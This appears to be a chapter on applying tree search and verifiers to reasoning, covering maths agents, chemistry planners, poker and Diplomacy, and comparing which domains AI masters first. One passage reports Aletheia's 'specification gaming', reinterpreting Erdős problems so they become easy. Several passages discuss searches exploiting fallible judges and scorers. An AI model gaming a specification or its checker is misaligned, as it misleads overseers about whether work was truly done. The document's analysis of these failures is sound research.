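A computer can run every program that AlphaEvolve or ERA writes, and Lean can check every tactic that AlphaProof tries. Most reasoning cannot be checked automatically in this way. A legal argument or a proof in a mathematics journal is written in ordinary language, and someone has to read it to find out whether it is sound. Since 2023, researchers have nonetheless applied tree search to this kind of reasoning, mostly on mathematics problems, where at least the final answer is often easy to check.

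### What changes when a node is a sentence

In Go, the search chooses among about 250 legal moves. A language model builds text from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, so a paragraph of 77 tokens has about as many possible versions as there are games of Go. Nearly all of them are gibberish and get a tiny probability from the model, but there are far too many sensible ones to list. The search therefore has to sample a few continuations, as AlphaProof does with tactics. Lean rejects tactics that don't work, but ordinary language has no equivalent check on which sentence can follow another.

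The designer also has to decide how long a step should be. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) recommends steps small enough for the model to produce varied candidates, but big enough for it to judge whether each candidate is likely to lead to a solution. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too long to write coherently in one go.

The world model becomes trivial. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, that in most of these systems the next state is just the text so far with the new step added. That prediction is always correct, but it is much less useful than Lean's list of remaining goals, because it gives the search only a longer text. If the new step is false, everything after it may depend on it.

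The judge must serve as the value function and often as the verifier too. It is usually a language model, either trained to score reasoning or prompted for a rating, and it makes mistakes.

### Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 as both policy and value function, without extra training. Their best-known test is Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

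Each step is one line of arithmetic. GPT-4 proposes several possible lines, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. For each candidate, it then rates three times whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program keeps the five best candidates. After three rounds, the program has an answer. The method is simpler than MCTS because it keeps no visit counts and never returns to a candidate it has dropped.

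On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of reasoning and 74% with tree search. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first line, and a model that writes straight through to its answer cannot go back and change that line.

Repeated attempts are a stronger baseline than a single chain of reasoning. The table counts a game as solved if any of 100 attempts was right, which is fair here because equations are easy to check.

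| Method | Games solved | Cost per game | Cost per solved game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers without reasoning | 33% | $0.13 | $0.39 |
| 100 chains of reasoning | 49% | $0.47 | $0.96 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 74% | $0.74 | $1.00 |

The tree solved the most games, but each solved game cost about as much as with independent chains.

Game of 24 also has little to do with ordinary language. It has a fixed list of moves and exact rules, and there are only 3,888 ways to combine four numbers in three steps. A conventional program could try them all in a fraction of a second.

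Yao and colleagues' 5 × 5 crossword task better shows the difficulty of judging partial solutions. The search fills in one word at a time and abandons a branch when GPT-4 decides that one of the remaining clues has become impossible. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles. GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct word because it did not recognise it, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum". Despite these mistakes, pruning improved the results. Without it, the search found the solutions to four puzzles, including three it had missed before, but submitted only one of them as its final answer, and the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%.

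In a creative writing task, GPT-4 wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from it and voted again. Members of the research team, who did not know which method had produced which passage, preferred the passage from tree search in 41 of 100 pairs and the one from a single chain of thought in 21. But having GPT-4 revise a plain draft a few times worked about as well as tree search. GPT-4 gave the revised drafts an average score of 7.67 out of 10 and the tree search passages 7.56.

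In Game of 24, the model proposing steps mattered more than the model judging them. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 only as judge lowered the success rate from 74% to 64%, while replacing it only as proposer lowered the rate to 31%.

### Training on what the search finds

Tree of Thoughts leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) at Tencent present AlphaLLM, which also trains the model on the best solutions its search finds. They wanted to recreate AlphaGo's success, which they attribute to plentiful self-play data, an effective tree search and unambiguous feedback. Language has no natural equivalent of self-play, so AlphaLLM creates new problems from existing ones.

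Each node in its tree is a chunk of text that can range from a few tokens to several sentences. AlphaLLM merges chunks that are nearly the same, and it gives more branches to the nodes where the choice matters most. To measure this, it takes the largest difference, I, between the estimated value of a node and that of any of its children. Under a simplifying assumption about how values are distributed, m children represent all the possible continuations with an error of at most

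I / (m − 1).

If the designer accepts an error of 0.1, a node where I is 0.4 needs five children, while one where I is 0.1 needs two.

AlphaLLM uses three critics in place of the clear result of a Go game. One estimates the expected reward from a partial solution, another checks individual steps, and the third judges the complete solution. The critics can use tools for work that language models do unreliably, such as arithmetic. AlphaLLM raised the accuracy of models with 70 billion parameters from 57.8% to 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 20.7% to 51.0% on the harder MATH benchmark.

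*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, January 2025) achieved more with a model a tenth of that size. It used MCTS with two small models, one that proposes steps and one that judges them. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), each step consists of an explanation in words and Python code that carries it out. Running the code catches steps whose code fails to run, but doesn't show whether a step was a good idea.

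Researchers had previously trained such judges on a score for every step, but it is hard to say whether a correct step deserves 0.6 or 0.7. Guan and colleagues instead trained a "process preference model" to prefer better steps to worse ones. They then improved both models over four rounds, using millions of solutions that the search had found for 747,000 problems.

The system raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the MATH benchmark from 58.8% to 90.0%, which was 4.5 points above o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It also solved an average of 8 of the 15 problems on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, which would place it among the top 20% of students who take it.

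These gains combine the effects of training and search, so unlike AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 Elo points, they don't measure how much tree search adds to a trained model. rStar-Math also reasons only partly in ordinary language. The code checks its calculations, and during training its solutions could be checked against known answers, but neither check would be available for a legal argument.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt and the rival route

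In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that does not use tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) briefly describes an attempt to train a model with MCTS in the manner of AlphaGo. DeepSeek split answers into steps, searched for solutions guided by a value model, trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

DeepSeek gives two reasons why this did not scale. First, the space of possible token sequences is exponentially larger than that of chess, so the team limited how far the search could extend each node, and the model then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search finds, and DeepSeek found it very hard to train one that judges individual steps well. DeepSeek could not start a cycle of improvement like AlphaGo Zero's.

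R1 instead learned by reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. The model writes several complete attempts at the same problem, and a simple program checks the final answers. Each attempt then gets the score

(r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each of those scores about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the first group more probable and those in the second less so. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

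This training doesn't require anyone to define a step or train a model to evaluate partial solutions. During it, DeepSeek's model began to write longer chains of reasoning in which it checked its work, noticed mistakes and tried other approaches. This is internal search, but the chains have no prescribed structure, unlike the search trees that MAV wrote out for chess. The model can abandon an idea after one line or pursue it for pages. Its failed attempts remain in the text, so it can use what it learned from them, whereas in most tree searches a branch contains no record of what went wrong in the others.

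Advocates of this route can also cite DeepSeek's report that reinforcement learning alone raised a large model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then trained smaller models to imitate the chains of reasoning written by its R1 model. One of them started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rStar-Math also used, and reached 92.8% on 500 MATH problems and 55.5% on the AIME while writing one chain per problem. Both scores are slightly higher than those of rStar-Math, which needed a tree search for each problem.

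Both models in this comparison started from the same small model, but DeepSeek's learned from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, while Guan and colleagues deliberately avoided learning from a stronger model. DeepSeek also failed specifically at training with MCTS at a large scale. DeepSeek concedes that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model is already available.

A fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation. Wei and colleagues warn that published gains are hard to compare because they mix up the size of the model, the cost of judging and the cost of checking. They suggest reporting approximately

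2 × P × T + 2 × P′ × T′ + V,

where P and P′ are the numbers of parameters in the policy and the judge, T and T′ are the tokens each processes, and V is the cost of any other checks. Suppose that a search writes 64 solutions of 1,000 tokens and that a judge of the same size as the policy reads them all. It then processes 128,000 tokens, about 13 times as many as a single chain of 10,000 tokens. To justify the search, it would have to beat the best use of 13 such chains, rather than just one.

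The survey also describes an advantage of external search over reinforcement learning, which can make a model worse at things it learned before. Search cannot do this because it doesn't change the model's weights. But the skills a model gains from reinforcement learning can also help it with related problems.

### How accurate the judge has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of the judge directly. A language model with 13 billion parameters had to translate questions into database queries and solve grade-school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. The team compared tree search with "re-ranking", in which the model writes a few complete programs and the judge picks one.

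The first experiments used artificial judges that had access to the right answers but reversed their scores a fixed share of the time. Tree search consistently did worse than the simpler methods when the judges were at most 80% accurate. At 90% accuracy, its performance rose sharply and it began to beat those methods.

One likely reason is that tree search relies on the judge repeatedly, while re-ranking uses its comparison only once, at the end. If a solution takes ten steps and the judge picks the right branch 90% of the time, independently at each step, the search stays on the right path in only 35% of cases. At 99% accuracy, the figure is 90%. Backtracking can repair some of these mistakes, but only if the judge later rates the branch as bad.

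Real judges were mostly below the threshold. GPT-4-Turbo picked the correct program over an incorrect one about 76% of the time on both sets of database questions and 94% of the time on the mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 64% of the time on Bird, the harder set of database questions, but 89% of the time when it was shown whether each program ran and what it returned.

Even with this help, tree search did not beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin on any task. With the best judge for the database questions, tree search correctly answered 67.5% of the easier set and 21.7% of Bird, while re-ranking answered 70.3% and 23.7%. Tree search was also far slower, taking between 263 and 405 seconds per question on Bird, depending on the judge, compared with 16 to 24 seconds for re-ranking.

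The generator and the judges date from 2023, and current models would do much better at both jobs. The 90% figure also depends on the tasks and the form of search. However, the tests may overstate how well tree search works on ordinary language, because the judges could use the results of running the programs. Sentences cannot be run, and without those results the GPT-3.5 judge scored 25 percentage points lower on Bird.

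The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues reaches much the same conclusion. Tree search works best when the final answer can be checked reliably, and there it typically gains 10–40% over taking the model's single most probable answer, though the results for Game of 24 show that this baseline is easy to beat. In open-ended writing the gains are usually marginal. If the judge's scores have little to do with correctness, more search can lower accuracy, because a longer search finds more wrong answers that the judge scores highly. The survey cites Chen and colleagues for this last point, so it is only partly independent support.

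### The limit set by a fallible verifier

Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts is right. A verifier passes all the right ones and also a share f of the wrong ones. Out of N attempts, it accepts pN right answers and (1 − p)fN wrong ones, so the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

N cancels out. Ten times as many attempts produce ten times as many accepted answers, but the same proportion of them is wrong.

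| Share of attempts that are right (p) | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Most accepted answers will be right only if the verifier's rate of accepting wrong answers, f, is smaller than about p, the share of attempts that are right. A verifier that catches 90% of errors is quite useful for homework, where half of the attempts may be right, but nearly useless for open problems, where perhaps one attempt in a hundred is right. Lean's f is practically zero, so we can trust a proof that passes even after thousands of failed attempts.

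In practice, more attempts can lower the share of accepted answers that are right, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of 10 problems and no chance of solving another 90, and let f be 1%. After one attempt at each problem, the verifier has accepted about three answers, and 67% of them are right. If the model instead keeps trying each problem until the verifier accepts an answer, up to 100 times, the verifier accepts about 67 answers. Nearly all of the 10 solvable problems have right answers, but the verifier has also accepted about 57 wrong answers to the other 90, so only 14% of the accepted answers are right.

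Checking each answer several times helps if the checks' errors are independent. Two independent checks that each pass 10% of wrong answers would together pass 1%. But if the same model does both checks, a wrong answer that passes once is likely to pass again. Suppose that only 1% of the answers are right, and that 2% of the wrong ones are convincing enough to pass every time. No number of checks can then raise the share of right answers among those that pass above about 34%.

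### Aletheia and 700 open problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at length. As The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* explains, one component proposes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker accepts the solution or the attempts run out. Aletheia does not build a tree, but it does all of this in ordinary language, so the calculation above applies.

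In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open in Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it returned 212 potentially correct answers. Mathematicians could not clearly grade 12 of them. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

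The 6.5% is a share of the answers that Aletheia's own checker accepted. The equivalent share of all 700 problems is just under 2%. The counts also give a rough estimate of f, if we exclude the 12 ambiguous cases and assume that the checker rejected no right answers, which nobody tested. On that assumption, 625 of the remaining 688 problems had no technically correct answer. The checker accepted wrong answers to 137 of those 625, so f was about 22%.

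This figure measures the whole loop, not a single check. If Aletheia had made ten attempts at each of those problems, a checker that passed only 2.4% of wrong drafts would have produced the same result. A loop that revises until the checker passes a draft therefore needs a much stricter checker than a single attempt does.

An f of 22% is good enough when most attempts are right. If two thirds of a model's solutions were correct, such a checker would raise the share to 90%. This may help explain why Aletheia did so much better on competition problems than on the Erdős problems. The Decoder reports an accuracy of 95.1% on 30 difficult competition problems. Aletheia gave a technically correct answer to only about 9% of the Erdős problems.

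A stricter checker would not have removed the 50 answers that were correct but did not address the intended question. Lean would have accepted them too, as it did when AlphaProof Nexus solved misstated problems. The Decoder writes that the researchers see this as a form of "specification gaming", in which the system reinterprets a question to make it easy. Feng and colleagues themselves give a more mundane explanation, that Aletheia had not been told the definitions Bloom's site uses and that some problems contained errors in transcription or in Erdős's original wording.

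Only five of the 13 useful answers seemed new, and three of those solved only part of a problem. In five other cases Aletheia found that someone had already published a solution, and in the remaining three it rediscovered one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four problems that Aletheia solved on its own. Feng and colleagues write that none of the five answers that seemed new would merit a research paper by itself, although mathematicians working with Aletheia and Deep Think later generalised one of them, for problem 1051, into a paper.

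Much of the work fell to the people who checked the answers. Non-specialists first reduced the candidates to 27, and experts then examined those. The slowest part was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. During these checks, the count of new solutions fell from an early nine to five. Feng and colleagues object when people claim that AI is accelerating science but count only the successes and leave out the hours people spend on wrong answers.

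Stronger models raise p, and results since then have been far more impressive. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. But it has become harder for checking to keep up. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified. For an earlier set of ten open problems, released in August, it had supplied a Lean proof for each, so mathematicians only had to check that the formal statements matched the problems.

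## Which domains become superhuman first

Programs surpassed the best human Go players about a decade ago, but most of the answers to Erdős problems that Aletheia's own checker accepted were wrong. Five conditions explain much of this difference between Go and mathematics.

The domains that become superhuman first tend to have a reliable verifier that takes little compute, since a search can make thousands of attempts and each one has to be checked. The program must also be able to reset and simulate the situation, so that it can try one step, go back and try another. The model has to be good enough to narrow the choices, because no search can try every possible proof. Feedback before the end of an attempt, such as a value function's estimate, lets the search drop bad branches early. Finally, it must be possible to do better than the best human, which rules out noughts and crosses because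 any careful adult already plays it perfectly.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | Reliable, cheap verifier | Reset and simulation | Model narrows the choices | Feedback before the end | Room above the best human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo to MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Superhuman |
| Gato, and chatbots at chess | Yes, but unused during play | Yes, but unused | Partly | Little | Yes | Below the best humans |
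| MAV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably superhuman at chess, given 12 minutes per move |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Silver-medal standard |
| AlphaProof Nexus and h1 | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Yes | Yes, with the best models | Partly | Yes | A few open problems solved |
| AlphaEvolve and ERA | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better than the best known results on some tasks |
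| Reasoning in ordinary language | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Unreliable | Yes | Rarely better than experts |

All seven domains can be simulated and leave room to outperform the best human, so neither condition explains why the results differ. Verifier quality best distinguishes the successes from the failures, followed by early feedback. AlphaProof had a nearly perfect verifier but could only estimate how far an unfinished proof was from completion, and it stayed below the best humans. AlphaEvolve broke records with scorers that were easier to exploit but scored every version of a program.

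The quality of the model seems to affect when systems become superhuman in a domain more than whether they do. Lean already checked proofs strictly in 2022, but Meta's prover solved less than half of the miniF2F test problems that year, and AlphaProof later solved almost all of them. The basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus needed the strongest Gemini model to prove any of the nine Erdős statements.

The table is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who fills it in already knows the results. All seven cases ran entirely on computers, so it also leaves out every domain where a single trial takes a day or costs a lot of money. Another limit, shown by Gato and the chatbots, is that a domain can meet the conditions without a particular system making use of them.

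### Does AI master first what is easy to verify?

In 2025, AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy each argued that verification largely determines what AI learns to do well. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei claims that how easily AI can be trained on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties of verifiable tasks: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of a check closely tracks quality, and checks rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expects AI to solve, within a few years, every solvable problem that has all five properties, and cites AlphaEvolve as perhaps the greatest public example so far.

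In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that AI improves fastest at tasks it can practise, which means it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. He contrasts neural networks, which automate tasks that people can verify, with the computers of the 1980s, which automated tasks that people could specify exactly, such as bookkeeping. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills generalise. Karpathy thinks this is why progress is "jagged", with mathematics and code far ahead of work that needs strategy or common sense.

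Both claims are about training, so they apply whether or not a system uses tree search. DeepSeek's R1, for example, learned from checked answers without tree search.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly propose verifiable benchmarks, the solved ones will mostly be verifiable whether or not verification helps.

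Performance is not simply proportional to how easily results can be verified. Lean checks a proof in combinatorics as strictly as one in number theory, but AlphaProof was far weaker in combinatorics. Chess is as easy to verify as any task can be, but general chatbots still play well below grandmaster level, probably because their developers have had little reason to pay for training them on it.

Factoring large numbers is a harder case for Wei's claim. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. A wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. Wei suggests turning pass-or-fail results into a graded reward by averaging them over many examples, which works when a model already solves some of them but doesn't help with a single open problem on which every attempt fails. Wei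 limits his claim to tasks that are possible to solve, so factoring does not strictly refute it. But if the only way to learn that a task is possible is to solve it, the claim is very hard to test.

People can also make a task much easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance, as Wei points out. Keles, a programmer whose work Wei recommends, adds that what a machine checks depends on human choices, and asks whether two people would ever write the same tests for the same system. Better tests therefore help a domain reach superhuman performance earlier, but only to the extent that they measure what people want.

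### Board games, code and mathematics

Board games without hidden information meet all five conditions, and AI reached superhuman performance in them first. Optimising algorithms and code is a close second. A computer can time a program or count its multiplications, and the search can build on each improved version. Success is uneven because it depends on someone writing a good scoring function.

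Formal mathematics has a stricter verifier than most code but provides less feedback before a proof is finished. It also needs a correct formal statement of the problem. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites ShadowBench, which tests how well systems translate research-level statements into formal ones. Lean accepted 61.8% of the best system's translations as well formed, but only 11.2% of all its translations meant the same as the original.

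Even a proof of the right statement need not be a new contribution. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) separate whether a proof is correct from whether the result is new and how the system obtained it. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Jana and colleagues describe, took eleven days and six billion output tokens. It was an achievement in formalization rather than discovery, because the theorem already had a proof and mathematicians supplied the formal target statements.

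Results from autumn 2026 are consistent with mathematics being among the first domains to become superhuman. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems whose final answers a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. A high score shows that a model can find answers the problem writers already know, which is different from solving open problems.

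OpenAI has also claimed to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Jana and colleagues list this among the headline results of AI in mathematics, but that is not an independent check of the proof. They add that OpenAI reportedly used an unreleased model, so other researchers cannot cross-check how the argument was produced and formalized. Researchers can recheck a formal proof without the model if mathematicians agree on the statement. OpenAI has warned that results in its 722 manuscripts that lack formal proofs could contain errors.

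None of these OpenAI systems is known to use tree search. Their results support the prediction that AI will reach superhuman performance in mathematics early, but they don't show that doing so required a search like AlphaZero's.

In competitive programming, contestants write programs that must pass hidden tests within a time limit. An AI system can write its own tests, for example by comparing a fast program's output on small inputs with that of a slow but obviously correct one. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 problems from the 2025 world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), and Google DeepMind reported that a version of Gemini solved 10. The best human team solved 11. Neither AI system is known to use tree search.

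OpenAI's models outscored every team, but the teams consisted of university students, so the result does not show that the models would beat the best professional programmers. The contest also could not show a large lead over the best human team, which solved 11 of the 12 problems.

### Planning chemical syntheses

Chemists usually plan how to make a complicated molecule by working backwards. They look for a reaction that would produce the target, then for reactions that would produce its ingredients, and so on until they reach chemicals they can buy. In *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (2017), Segler, Preuss and Waller treated this as a tree search and combined MCTS with neural networks, as AlphaGo did.

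In a tree search for planning chemical syntheses, a position is a set of molecules still to be made, and a move is a reaction run in reverse. The system uses about 300,000 reaction rules extracted from 12.4 million published reactions. About 46,000 of these rules fit a typical molecule, nearly 200 times the number of moves available in a typical Go position. A policy network narrows them to 50 at most. In 72.5% of tests on newer reactions, those 50 included the reaction chemists had used. A second network rejects reactions that are unlikely to work, and quick simulated continuations estimate whether the search is getting closer to purchasable materials.

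The program found routes for 95% of 497 test molecules, with up to three five-minute searches per molecule. Random sampling from the same policy, without a tree, found routes for 90% but took about 21 times as long on average. A best-first search with the policy found routes for 84%. The tree therefore mainly saved time, and most of the knowledge was in the policy.

Segler and colleagues then asked 45 chemists to compare the program's routes with published ones for nine molecules, without telling them which was which. The chemists chose the program's route 57% of the time, a preference that the team did not consider significant. This suggests that the program planned about as well as the chemists who devised the published routes, at least on drug-like molecules. The result does not show superhuman planning, and the program could not handle natural products, the complex molecules that living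 things make.

Chemistry also lacks a fast simulator like the one Go has. Segler and colleagues explain that testing whether a reaction works takes either an experiment or a quantum-mechanical calculation, and the calculation usually takes longer than the experiment, so a program cannot learn from millions of such trials. Databases rarely include failed reactions, so the team had to generate 100 million artificial examples to train its filter.

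General language models have since helped where the fixed rules fell short. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthEx, in which language models propose a strategy, write the reactions themselves, and criticise and repair the route. The team tested it on 1,098 natural products against AiZynthFinder, a conventional planner that searches a library of rules.

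| Method | Natural products with a complete route |
|---|---|
| AiZynthFinder, up to 30 minutes per molecule | 13.8% |
| SynthEx alone | 25.0% |
| SynthEx, with a short AiZynthFinder search to finish the routes | 63.9% |

The longer search examined a median of about 29,000 nodes per molecule and still failed on most of them, because its library lacked the necessary reactions. A missing reaction is like a move to which the policy gives zero probability. Once SynthEx had supplied the unusual steps, a short search could find the remaining ones. SynthEx is one of the closest systems in this field to the proposal of combining a generalist model with tree search.

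The percentages make the comparison look clearer than it is. A planner that can write any reaction can also reach purchasable materials through one that would fail, and SynthEx guards against this mainly with another language model. *RetroPlanner* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often count a molecule as solved once a route reaches purchasable materials, whether or not the route is practical. Its planner also compares routes by the plausibility of the reactions and the price of the ingredients, which are better proxies but still no substitute for experiments.

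Expert ratings provide some reassurance. Ten chemists rated 148 key steps from SynthEx and from published syntheses without knowing their origin. They rated SynthEx's steps equally feasible but slightly lower in strategic value. If there were no ties, a random published step would have a higher strategic rating than a random SynthEx step about 57% of the time. However, Armstrong and colleagues included only the 47 of 70 molecules for which SynthEx's strategy resembled the published one. They have not tested the routes in a laboratory.

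For a molecule called melonine, for example, SynthEx chose a key step that an expert group had already tried. The group's experiment failed because the molecule could not bend into the required shape. SynthEx reaches the step through a different intermediate. The group's leader, a co-author of the SynthEx paper, thinks this may avoid the problem, and his team intends to try it.

It is also unclear how long chemistry will need an external search. In *Rachel* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose which part of a route to work on and when to start again, while a separate program only carried out and checked its steps. GPT-5.5 completed routes for 111 of 120 molecules, compared with between 6 and 15 when fixed rules determined these choices. As with the basic agent for Lean proofs, a strong general model did well without tree search.

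### Hidden information and negotiation

Standard tree search can fail even in a game with a clear winner, such as poker. In their paper on the poker program Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain why, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret.

Suppose that the first player's search assumes that the opponent will choose each option a third of the time. The value of playing rock is then

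⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = 0,

for a draw against rock, a loss to paper and a win over scissors. Paper and scissors also have a value of 0, so the search has no reason not to play rock every time. But an opponent who noticed this would always play paper, and the true value of rock would be −1. In Go, a position has the same value however often the program would choose to enter it. With hidden information, the value depends on the probabilities of all the player's choices, so a search that stores one fixed number at each node can be badly wrong.

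Pluribus first played against copies of itself to develop a rough strategy for the whole game. During play it searches ahead, but at the end of each branch it assumes every player can choose among four ways of continuing: the rough strategy, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A plan that works against only one of these scores poorly, so the search finds a more balanced mixture of moves.

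Pluribus was superhuman at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019, years before any system reached that level in mathematics. Over 10,000 hands, it faced five opponents at a time from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won over $1 million at poker. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, it won an average of about $480 per 100 hands. Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, says professionals consider this a decisive margin.

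This early success fits the five conditions, because dealing and playing out hands takes very little computation. Computing the rough strategy took eight days on one server and cost about $144. Luck makes the result of a single hand a poor guide to skill, but averaging over many hands removes most of the noise. Hidden information required a different kind of search, but practice still took little computation.

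Diplomacy is a board game of negotiation in which seven players make private agreements, which they are free to break, and then all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program that combines a language model with a planner. The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do, and chooses a move for Cicero. The language model then writes messages that fit the planned moves. Experts rated 37% of Cicero's messages as high quality, compared with 21% for a language model that received neither the plan nor the state of the game.

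Cicero played at a strong human level but not a superhuman one. In 40 online games against people, it finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

AlphaZero's method of learning from self-play works less well in Diplomacy when a program must cooperate with humans. Bakhtin and colleagues had built a program that was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but the same approach did poorly among several humans, even without conversation, because it did not behave as human allies expect. They also note that programs that learn to communicate only with one another can develop language that people cannot understand. Their later program, Cicero, therefore learned from over 125,000 human games and was penalised during training for straying too far from human behaviour.

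This is a problem for an idea that Hassabis discussed with Patel in 2024. He was very optimistic about generating training data by having systems converse with each other, as AlphaGo had improved by playing itself. Conversations between two copies of a model are easy to generate, but they show how the copies respond to each other, and a negotiator needs to know how people respond. In Diplomacy, for example, a program can simulate the board exactly but can only approximate the other players.

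### Laboratories and management

In laboratory science, the verifier is usually an experiment, which can be reliable but is slow and uses up materials. An automated laboratory running 1,000 experiments a day would need over 13 years to run as many experiments as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. A system for laboratory work therefore requires a model that needs far fewer trials, or a simulator accurate enough to replace most of them. Areas of science with such a simulator, or a large stock of past measurements, should advance much sooner than those without. Some questions would be slow to answer even with unlimited equipment. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to test.

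Management and other work that depends on open-ended judgment meet the fewest conditions. Nobody can restart a company from the same point to see what a different decision would have done. People also disagree about how to weigh profits against employee welfare, or next year against the next decade, so there may be no single result to verify.

Even with an agreed goal, a project's result depends heavily on luck. Suppose a better way of running projects raises their chance of success from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a fair comparison would need about 1,600 projects run with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A poker program can play that many hands very quickly, but few companies run that many comparable projects in a decade.

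The same problem makes it hard to tell who the best human manager is, or whether a system could outperform them. A model can learn from managers' writing and from ratings of its advice. But raters can judge only whether the advice sounds good, because its consequences may take years to appear, so a system could become better than any human manager without anyone being able to show it.

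## Why the gains stay in one domain

Go meets all five conditions, but mastering it did not make programs any better at law or chemistry. People call such systems "narrow", but the word has three meanings, and each requires different evidence.

A system may do only one kind of task. AlphaZero's chess network cannot take text as input, and MAV cannot hold a conversation because its training text contained only board games. Another system may do many kinds of task but be superhuman at only one. For example, a general model could write better contest programs than any human and still give mediocre legal advice. Finally, a system may be superhuman in typical situations but fail in unusual ones within the same domain, as the strongest Go programs do.

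Replacing a Go network with a general model lets the system attempt other tasks. This change doesn't settle whether superhuman strength at one task transfers to others, or whether people can find weaknesses in it if they look for them.

### Four mechanisms

Designers usually train a value function for a single goal, and its estimates don't measure progress toward other goals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's value function estimates its chance of winning. A position with a value of 0.99 could lead to a win by one point or by fifty, so the value is little use to a player who wants the largest possible margin or a teacher who wants a close game. A search also couldn't simply prefer low values if both players were trying to lose, because the values assume that both are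 trying to win. KataGo's policy has the same limitation, since it learns to copy searches that used this value function.

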